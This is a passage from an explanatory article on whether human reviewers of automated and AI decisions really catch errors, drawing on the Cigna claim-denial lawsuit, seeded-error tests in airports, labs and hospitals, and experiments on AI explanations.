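That is one of the arguments in a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported on a Cigna program called PxDx. The program compared the diagnosis on a medical claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If they didn't match, the program marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022,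 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A doctor could reach the same 1.2-second average by signing a batch of 50 after one minute without looking at any of the claims, so the average doesn't show that doctors looked at each one.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that their plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and that state rules required a thorough, fair and objective investigation of each claim. Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. The company also says no one was denied care, because the patients had already been treated. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some legal claims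 and allowed others to proceed. Judges at that stage assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

The patients argue that their contract promised them a doctor's individual judgment, so it matters little whether the program counts as AI, and they don't need to show that the list was a bad one. If the doctors never refused to sign, a program that signed every denial would have produced the same results. Some of those denials would also have survived a careful review, but those patients may still have lost the judgment that the plan promised. The argument's weakness is that an insurer can promise less in future contracts.

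California has since limited that option with a law, effective January 2025, that requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own circumstances, including any relevant medical history. The law doesn't set a minimum review time, so the outcome of a future dispute could still depend on what the professional did before signing.

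### Who takes the blame?

The Dutch authority fined Uber rather than its risk team, and Cigna's patients sued the company rather than the doctors who signed the denials. In other cases, the person working most closely with the machine has often faced worse consequences.

Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone" from such cases, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. On Flight 447, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly handing control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand in those conditions. Much of the blame still went to the pilots. Elish argues that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

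A later case fits the pattern closely. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also criticized Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

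The case also shows why the idea can't excuse every operator. Vasquez had brakes, a clear view of the road and the job of watching it. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a driver who chooses to look at a phone is more responsible than one whose mind wanders after uneventful hours. But blaming the driver needn't reduce the company's responsibility. Uber designed a job that people do badly, and that would have been a failing even if Vasquez had looked up in time.

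Data protection law avoids part of the problem by placing its duties on organizations. The ICO warns advertisers that they can't transfer their responsibility by leaving a campaign to an AI agent. An employer can't transfer its data protection duties to a hiring manager either, though it can still discipline or dismiss the manager. Nominal review in hiring also harms candidates, even when the manager takes no blame. If an employer passes off the manager's clicks as real involvement, the rejected candidate loses the right to an explanation and a second look.

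Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make this worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimize faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person who has the final say. A government that might otherwise have abandoned an unreliable fraud detector can add a reviewer and keep using it.

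Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the system. The agency would have to test its reviewers before the system affected anyone.

One reply to Green's proposal is that human review sometimes works. Child-welfare workers overrode miscalculated risk scores, though nobody had shown beforehand that they would. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong much less often when a person had reviewed them. If a legislature dropped its requirement for human review and an agency kept using the software, people could have less protection. Green's proposal avoids this only if somebody can stop the agency from using the system.

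Another reply is that a requirement for human involvement needn't legitimize a bad system if courts look at what the reviewers did. Neither the Amsterdam judges nor the British regulator accepted token involvement as enough, whether it was the existence of a risk team or a dashboard and a click. But such enforcement comes late. The Dutch authority issued its fine four years after the period it investigated, while the drivers had lost their income from Uber immediately.

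Green's approval process could also become a formality. A committee that meets once a month and has 40 systems to approve might read the applications with as little care as the hiring manager read the red ones. Evidence from a test is harder to approve without scrutiny than a promise that somebody will be watching, but the committee would need to know whether the test resembled the real job. For example, managers who read every job application during a two-week trial may stop once 300 arrive in a day.

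## How can you measure whether a review step catches anything?

An agency that wants to show that its reviewers are useful has to show what would change if a program that always says yes took their place. The program costs almost nothing and lets every error through. The reviewers' advantage over it is the errors they stop, minus the harm they do to correct items and the cost of their time:

value = (errors caught × cost of an error) − (correct items wrongly changed × cost of each) − cost of review

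### 128 overrides

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 items, of which 200 are wrong and 9,800 are correct. Each missed error costs $200, and each wrong change to a correct item costs $10. Reviewers spend 90 seconds on each item and earn $20 an hour, so the review costs $5,000. The table compares two teams, both with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| | Hit rate of 15 percent | Hit rate of 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
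| Errors caught | 30 | 160 |
| Correct items wrongly changed | 98 | 98 |
| Override rate | 1.28 percent | 2.58 percent |
| Value of the step | $20 | $26,020 |

The second team catches more than five times as many errors, but its override rate is only 1.3 percentage points higher. A manager who watched only that rate could easily attribute the difference to a slightly worse batch of items.

The override rate does limit the hit rate, though. A team that overrides 128 items can't have caught more than 128 of the 200 errors, so its hit rate is at most 64 percent. In general, the hit rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the base rate.

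Many organizations don't know what an error costs them, but they can work out how much it would have to cost for the review step to pay for itself. The first team's false alarms and wages come to $5,980, so each of its 30 catches has to save at least $199. The second team's catches need to save only $37 each. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar break-even price to judge AI tools that save time but let more errors through.

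Lijo also works out when checking stops being worthwhile. In this model, a worker who checks a draft for V minutes finds an error that is there with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If an escaped error costs c minutes of later work and a repair costs R minutes, checking pays only when the share of wrong drafts is above

κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system's error rate is below the threshold, somebody has to audit enough drafts and find no errors in them. The number needed is about 3 divided by the threshold, which here is 352 drafts. If c, the time lost to an escaped error, were 100,000 minutes, it would be about 60,000 drafts. An organization whose reviewers have been rubber-stamping can't use their clean record as evidence of a low error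 rate, because nobody was looking for the errors.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared the decisions of bail judges who could overrule an algorithm with the results of always accepting its recommendations. The judges worked in a single US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

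Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached a less discouraging result by comparing a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone. The method requires an experiment that randomly selects which cases come with a recommendation. In the court data, replacing the judge with a risk score or a language model made decisions less accurate. Both results can be true, since a judge may improve decisions a good deal in one court and little in another, depending on the algorithm and on what else the judge knows.

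This comparison is hard to make in courts because nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back for trial. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to get around this gap in the evidence. Most review queues have a similar gap because nobody follows up on the items that reviewers approve. An organization can fill it by planting known errors in the queue.

### Planting known errors

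A seeded error is a known error placed in a reviewer's queue to test whether the reviewer catches it. Suppose an AI system approves employees' expense claims and a clerk confirms each approval. A test could work like this:

1. Someone outside the clerk's team collects errors the system has really made and builds new claims around them, such as a hotel bill claimed twice or a meal with no receipt.
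2. The same person prepares correct claims that look equally unusual, to measure false alarms.
3. Software slips both kinds into the queue at random times, a few in every hundred, with ordinary names and claim numbers.
4. It records what the clerk does and withdraws every planted claim afterward, so that no money goes out.
5. The tester divides the seeds caught by the seeds shown, separately for each kind of error.

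If the clerk sees 60 seeds and catches nine, the measured hit rate is 15 percent. With only 60 seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 26 percent. The first team in the earlier example would lose $2,780 at the low end and gain $4,420 at the high end. With 600 seeds and 90 catches, the interval narrows to between 12 and 18 percent.

Busy queues reach these numbers quickly. If 3 percent of items are seeds, a reviewer must see 2,000 items to encounter 60 seeds. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items a shift would need a day and a half, while a programmer who answers 90 permission prompts a day would need about a working month. Pooling results from many programmers is faster, but it measures only the group as a whole.

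The catch rate also depends on which errors are planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers at several levels, from subtle to blatant, and measured how many of them AI reviewers caught. For almost every system, the average catch rate rose as the errors became more blatant. The strongest systems still caught between 57 and 73 percent of the subtlest errors, and the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. A single catch rate therefore means little without a description of the errors, because the same reviewer can score high or low depending on who chose them.

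Testers may also forget whole kinds of error. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Seven of the errors got past every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. A person checking expenses might likewise overlook a missing receipt, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

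The tester also has to decide what counts as a catch. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Its developers planted errors in the system's output and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. They then revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the output contained a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct. Their stated disagreement distinguished good output from bad fairly well, but their revisions hardly did. If an item goes ahead unless the reviewer changes something, only the revisions matter.

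### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have long tested their security staff this way. Threat image projection merges a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife with the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system shows at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the image of the bag again with the fake threat removed.

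Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many fake threats each screener must see before the scores can separate skill from luck. Psychologists judge this by a test's reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

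On average, a screener had to see 125 fake threats in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The average screener saw 345. Reliability grew with the length of the test as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to 0.82, and each further doubling adds less.

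The test became less informative over the four years because the screeners' hit rate rose toward 90 percent. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, small differences are mostly luck. By the last half-year, each screener would have had to see 728 fake threats for the test to reach a reliability of 0.9, and none saw that many. The data don't show whether the screeners became better at finding threats or learned to recognize the pictures. The airport said it replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year, so many may have stayed in use for a long time.

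Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of the items. Those who scored higher on fake threats were more likely to find the real items, with the odds almost 50 percent higher for each standard deviation in the score. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a screener who catches 90 percent of fakes won't necessarily catch 90 percent of real bombs.

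Seeds are therefore more useful for seeing who is doing well, or whether a team is getting worse, than for estimating the hit rate in the value formula. An organization that needs the true rate has to compare its seed results with results from a more realistic test, as the airport did with its covert tests.

The airport's data also contain no usable false-alarm rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained electronics or large bottles of liquid that the passenger should have taken out.

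Planting errors also changes the reviewer's job. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports use fake threats partly to make targets more common. The hit rate may fall once the seeding stops, so a company that plants errors for only one month may overestimate how many its reviewers usually catch. Seeding can also make people careless. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake.

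### Seeds that give themselves away

A reviewer who can recognize a seed can flag it without finding the error in it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these merged images and judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The screeners saw such problems in 65 percent of the images of loose objects in a tray, but in only 8 percent of those of bags and suitcases.

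Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the technique still works, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. They also warn that screeners may learn to search for flaws in the images instead of for weapons. Their hit rate would then rise while real weapons became easier to smuggle.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, worked hard to keep its analysts from recognizing test cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division made up criminal cases and sent them through the police property room like real evidence, aiming for 5 percent of the laboratory's caseload. From 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases and recognized 51 of them, or about 6 percent, as tests.

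Analysts recognized fake cases from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody using it would have held it. Another correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar," although she had never examined it. The laboratory gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a fake case and fined them a dollar for a wrong guess. It learned from their explanations how to make better fakes, but the reward also made analysts unusually alert to tests.

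Announcing a test has a larger drawback. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which crime laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones.

The people who prepare the planted test cases can also make mistakes. The Houston analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, and the surprising results came from mistakes in preparing the samples. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that the quality division thought was pure cocaine but had contaminated. In a less careful program, staff might have recorded this as the analyst's error.

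A perfect record also depends on what counts as satisfactory. In one of the fake cases, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, and the drug analysis then made that examination impossible. In another, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases, and those changes are arguably more valuable than the perfect record.

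### A second reviewer who can't see the first answer

Seeded errors test reviewers on mistakes that somebody thought of. To learn what errors the system actually makes, an organization can have a second person judge a random sample of ordinary items without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include items the first reviewer approved, because the missed errors are among them.

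In the earlier example, the team with the 15 percent hit rate approved 9,872 items, of which 170 were wrong. That is 1.72 percent. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 approved items and is good but not perfect, with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The auditor will correctly flag about 14 of the 17 errors, and will wrongly flag about 10 of the 983 correct items. A company that took the auditor's word would put the error rate at 2.4 percent. If the auditor's own rates are known, the company can correct for them:

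true error rate = (share flagged − auditor's false-alarm rate) / (auditor's hit rate − auditor's false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0236 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 1.72 percent. The company can then estimate that about 170 errors got through. The reviewers caught another 30, so the total is about 200 and their hit rate is about 15 percent. If nobody knows the auditor's rates, a third person can examine the flagged items and remove the false alarms, but won't find errors that the auditor missed.

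The method fails if the second person knows the first answer, and in practice they usually do. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) had observers watch nurses in a children's hospital, where a second nurse had to check many of the drugs. Of 3,563 doses that required this check, 36 (1 percent) got an independent one. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Nurses nominally followed the rule for almost every dose, but the required checks took 6.4 minutes each and had no significant link with fewer errors.

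Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose. They may have picked the cases where a second check was most useful, or careful nurses may have asked for second checks more often. An observational study can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the randomized trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses gave drugs in simulations that contained planted errors. Nurses working alone detected 66.3 percent of the errors, and pairs checking independently detected 77.7 percent. If each member of a pair had been as good as a nurse working alone and they had missed errors independently, the pairs would have caught 1 − 0.337², or 89 percent. Some errors were probably hard for everyone. Some nurses also made less effort when they knew a colleague would check after them, especially those early in their careers. In that group, pairs did no better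 than single nurses. Among experienced nurses, single nurses detected 63.2 percent of the errors and pairs detected 82.5 percent. The extra check took about five minutes for each set of drugs.

Keeping a second check blind depends mostly on the order of the steps. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original prescription before seeing the first nurse's check. The Houston laboratory similarly hid the first firearms examiner's notes from the second. In eight of 40 such examinations, the two examiners reached different conclusions, which they resolved by discussion. Hundl and colleagues don't say which examiner was right in those eight cases, so the figure measures disagreement rather than error.

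### How long did they look?

Review software usually records how long each item stays open, so time is the easiest measure to collect after the override rate. A reviewer who approves a 400-word letter in five seconds hasn't read it. An organization can work out the shortest time anyone would need to read each kind of item, then count the decisions that took less.

Very fast decisions should be counted separately for each kind of item, because an average would hide the difference when a hiring manager reads the promising applications and only glances at the rest. Some very fast decisions will still be sound.

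A long review time proves little about whether the reviewer checked the item. Reviewers who know there is a minimum time can leave the item open and answer email, so blocking the "approve" button for 20 seconds doesn't ensure a check. Reviewers can also work slowly and still follow the machine, as did the annotators who took longer when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The double-checks in the children's hospital lasted more than six minutes without any clear benefit. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were present when nurses double-checked a drug. All 29 reached the simulated patient, even though the nurses had discussed the incorrect step in 14 of them.

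An organization can detect this kind of dependence by varying the machine's answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This method works even when nobody knows which decision is right. If reviewers approve an application with a score of 80 and reject the identical one with a score of 60, the score determines the decision. Some influence is reasonable when scores are informative, but a reviewer whose decisions always follow the score adds nothing to it.

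### Good reviewers, bad reviewers and luck

A team's average can hide large differences between reviewers, as it did among the bail judges. If one reviewer in ten catches most errors and the others catch almost none, the organization would do better to learn what that person does than to retrain everyone.

Small tests can produce large differences between reviewers by chance. Suppose ten reviewers all have a true hit rate of 15 percent and each sees 60 seeds. The luckiest will typically score about 22 percent and the unluckiest about 8 percent. A manager who rewarded the first and dismissed the second would be responding to noise. Judging from the airport figures, a test probably needs at least 100 to 200 seeds per person, and more if the reviewers have similar hit rates.

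Reviewers also differ in how readily they object. Someone who stops a tenth of all items will catch more planted errors than someone who stops a hundredth, even if both are equally good at recognizing errors. Planting correct items as well shows how often each reviewer objects wrongly, so each person's hit rate should appear next to their false-alarm rate.

### Errors that the other checks miss

Many queues also have an automatic check before or after the reviewer. The reviewer should then get credit only for errors that the automatic check misses. The tester runs the same seeded errors past both and counts those that only the reviewer stops. This number replaces "errors caught" in the value formula, and the only false alarms that count against the reviewer are those the automatic check didn't also raise.

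Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 seeded errors and a reviewer catches 40. If the reviewer is equally likely to catch any of them, about eight of the 40 will be among the 20 that the classifier missed. If the reviewer notices only obvious errors, which the classifier also catches, the number could be zero. The reviewer's hit rate is 40 percent in both cases. The software testers in Anthropic's experiment came close to the second case, adding six catches to the classifier's 937.

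Litvak's systems overlapped less in the errors they caught. The best caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93, 22 more than the best one alone. A mediocre checker can therefore be worth having if it catches errors the others miss. However, Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and combining checkers also combines their false alarms.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a related measure, the coincident-failure ratio, for whether a checker is blind to the same things as the system it checks:

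ratio = share of the system's own errors that the checker misses / share of independently planted errors that the checker misses

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer misses the system's own errors as often as planted ones. If a reviewer misses 30 percent of planted errors but 60 percent of the AI's own, perhaps because the AI's errors read smoothly, the ratio is 2. A test with planted errors alone would then have predicted half as many misses as actually occur. Calculating the ratio therefore requires both planted errors and a blind audit to find the system's own errors. The paper recommends calculating it separately for each kind of error, with confidence intervals, and repeating the calculation whenever the model changes. It also recommends keeping the planted errors secret and rotating them.

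### Seven conditions for a useful review

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also lists conditions under which a person's review can add something to a machine's, with indicators for each. The last column below adds ways the indicators can mislead.

| Condition | Indicator in the paper | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded errors without the machine's help | The reviewer may do worse once the machine's answer is visible |
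| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | An open window isn't attention |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | A complete record may contain facts that nobody read |
| Judgment before verdict | Share of decisions recorded before the machine's answer appears; rate of disagreement | A reviewer can enter a careless first answer and then switch |
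| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate compared with the machine's error rate | Reviewers learn to recognize the seeds; overrides may hit the wrong items |
| Organizational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | A separate department may use the same rulebook and make the same mistakes |
| Power to halt | Time taken to stop the system in drills | Staff may hesitate when stopping it costs money |

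Only the two catch rates measure whether reviewers find errors. The other indicators mostly show whether reviewers could find them, which helps explain a bad result but can't replace measuring the catch rates. The table also has no false-alarm rate, although the paper's method for planting errors includes error-free items.

The paper adds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing," but that is true only after the person has reviewed enough items. If 2 percent of items are wrong, a batch of 20 has a two-in-three chance of containing no errors, and even a perfect reviewer would then approve everything. The chance of an error-free batch falls below 5 percent at about 150 items.

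### Judging a particular queue

The cheapest measurements can sometimes settle the matter, so it makes sense to begin with them.

1. Write down what would happen to each item if a program approved everything, and what an error that got through would cost.
2. Have someone judge a random sample of items without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's. This gives a rough base rate, after correction for the auditor's own mistakes.
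3. Divide the override rate by the base rate. If reviewers override 0.2 percent of items and 2 percent are wrong, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, and the step may already have failed.
4. Count the decisions that were too fast for anyone to have read the item, separately for approvals and refusals.
5. If the step is still in contention, plant errors of several kinds and difficulties, along with correct items that look unusual. A few hundred will do for a team, but judging individuals takes a hundred or more each.
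6. Run the same seeds past any automatic check and count what the reviewers add.
7. Calculate the value at both ends of the confidence interval. If the step loses money at one end and pays at the other, plant more errors before deciding. Where users can complain or appeal, compare the result with the mistakes they have proved, which set a minimum.
8. Repeat the test when the model, the staff or the workload changes, and replace any seeds that reviewers have started to recognize.

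## How can the work be arranged so that people really check?

If reviewers miss too many planted errors, an organization can change what the reviewers see, which items they get, or what happens to them when they object. One of the simplest changes is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has given their own.

### Answering before the machine does

Suppose a reviewer and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 items. The model gets 50 wrong. The reviewer, working without seeing the model's answers, is right 90 percent of the time, both on the items the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. They will then disagree on 45 of the model's 50 wrong answers and 95 of its 950 right ones. Someone who rechecks only those 140 items will see 45 of the 50 errors, and about a third of the model's answers they check will be wrong, compared with a twentieth of all 1,000.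 If the reviewer sees the model's answers first and goes along with them, there will be no disagreements to recheck.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people should see an AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole, while 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each case. Some participants answered alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw it from the start. In both groups, those who saw it from the start did worse when the AI was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the findings favor software that makes users commit to a first hypothesis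 before showing them the AI's output.

With this method, the AI saves the reviewer little time because the reviewer has to do the whole task. The method also doesn't suit permission prompts, because a user can't guess which command an agent will propose next.

A reviewer's first answer, given before seeing the model's, is useful only if the organization keeps it. A reviewer who can replace it afterward may discard a correct judgment. At Duolingo, annotators labeled texts before anyone consulted the model, and Gao and colleagues had a senior expert review some of the disagreements. In unclear cases, the annotator's label stood unless there was good evidence against it.

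### Do written reasons help?

A more popular remedy is to have the AI explain itself, in the hope that reviewers will notice bad reasons. Researchers from Harvard Business School and other institutions tested this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*). They had 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates) screen 48 real proposals for making health care more equitable. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the recommendation with written reasons. Each proposal had a 2.5-minute timer.

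| Share of decisions that matched the AI's | No advice shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54 percent | 73 percent | 75 percent |
| AI recommended passing | 78 percent | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| AI recommended rejecting | 38 percent | 60 percent | 65 percent |

Most of the extra agreement came from the recommendation itself. Adding reasons raised agreement by two percentage points overall and by five when the AI recommended rejection. The effect of reasons was clearest when the AI rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion. In those cases, evaluators followed it 12 points more often than when it gave no reasons. The advice had a similar overall effect on experts and non-experts.

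More agreement would be welcome if it led to better decisions. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that evaluators did better with either kind of advice than with none, but no better with reasons than with a bare recommendation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a further revision in which only bare recommendations improved decisions. Reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The versions differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but neither found that adding reasons to a recommendation improved decisions.

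The time limit may be part of the reason. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of five criteria, which together would take more than four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. When the AI rejected a proposal on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule the AI, especially if they were given its reasons. They may have clicked around more because they already had doubts.

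The dermatology experiment shows that reasons can improve the average decision while weakening the check. The table shows how the public's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With reasons from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

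The AI was right about 10 of every 12 photographs, so following it more closely improved accuracy on average. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, the AI's reasons would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 58 percent of the time. A company that wants the highest average accuracy might keep the reasons, while one that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes should worry about them. The physicians were much better at resisting the AI's errors, and the reasons helped them whether the AI was right or wrong.

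Other experiments also found that reasons made people follow advice more without catching more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), reasons raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode 37.7 percent of wrong advice with reasons and 40 percent without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied somewhat more on the AI, but accuracy did not change substantially. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found through eye tracking that users looked more at the explanation and less at the schedule they were supposed to be judging.

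But two studies found the opposite. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI model's help. When the model was wrong, they still reached the right answer 47.5 percent of the time if they saw its reasons, compared with 27.5 percent if they saw only its answer. With reasons, they got 72.5 percent of all questions right, while the model alone got 60 percent. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians' diagnoses were 7.2 percent better when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only its answer.

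One likely explanation for the difference is how easily people can check the reasons. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. Someone answering a law school question can compare each step of an argument with the passage on the screen. But if people with no medical training read that a mole's two halves don't match, they don't know how much mismatch is normal.

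A reviewer needs evidence that is quicker to check than the decision itself, such as the sentence in a contract that supports a claim. A report of file changes, for example, helped automated approvers stop harmful commands. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

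Asking the model to defend its answer is a weak check. MIT Sloan reports that GPT-4 became more persuasive when users challenged it. Another idea is to give people the evidence for and against each option without a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this and found no significant improvement, partly because participants didn't engage much with the evidence.

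### A judge that flags 70 percent of scenes

Software can also flag possible faults and leave the decision to the reviewer. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe how their company reviews 15-second video ads that AI generates from product listings. AI "judges" look for problems such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. The reviewer accepts or rejects each finding, answers six questions about the ad and adds anything the judges missed.

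Five employees reviewed 120 ads this way. Two reviewers, one of them from the original five, later reviewed 60 of the same ads with the findings hidden. A review took a median of 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without. At $20 an hour, that is about $1.40 compared with $1.00. Reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes with the findings and 26 percent without. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the gap, because reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes without the findings marked only 35 percent.

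The findings may also have kept one reviewer attentive. When the reviewer who saw the ads both with and without the findings worked without them, they marked 25 percent of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12 percent in the last 20, and their median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, this reviewer had marked 61 percent and 59 percent of scenes in the same two groups.

It is harder to tell whether the findings helped people see more faults or only led them to agree with more of the faults suggested to them. The product judge had flagged 91 percent of the scenes in which any reviewer marked the product wrong. But it flagged 70 percent of all scenes, so flagging the same number at random would have covered about 70 percent of the marked ones. Reviewers could also create a mark by accepting a finding, so their marks aren't independent evidence that the judge was right.

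Better evidence comes from 120 scenes in other ads, which people labeled without seeing the judge's output. The judge flagged 56 scenes and caught 26 of the 29 defective ones. Flagging 56 at random would have caught about 14, so the judge does find real defects. But 30 of its 56 flags were false alarms, while people accepted 75 percent of its findings in the main review.

That acceptance rate could still be reasonable if the main review contained more defective scenes. On the labeled scenes, the judge had a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 33 percent. If the same rates applied to the main review, the share of scenes with a defect would be

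(0.70 − 0.33) / (0.90 − 0.33) ≈ 0.65

About five in six of the judge's flags would then be right, and the reviewers who worked without findings would have missed most of the defects. However, this estimate is based on 29 defective scenes and assumes that the judge behaved the same way on both sets of ads. If the judge flagged the products in the main review more readily, people may have accepted many false alarms. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust. Having someone label the same 60 ads without seeing the findings or the reviewers' marks would help settle this.

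### Fewer items, or a close look at a sample

An organization can also let software settle routine items and send people only the uncertain or dangerous ones. A larger share of those items will be wrong, and reviewers are less likely to miss errors when errors are more common. People may also add little by checking the routine items. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone on claims where the AI was very confident.

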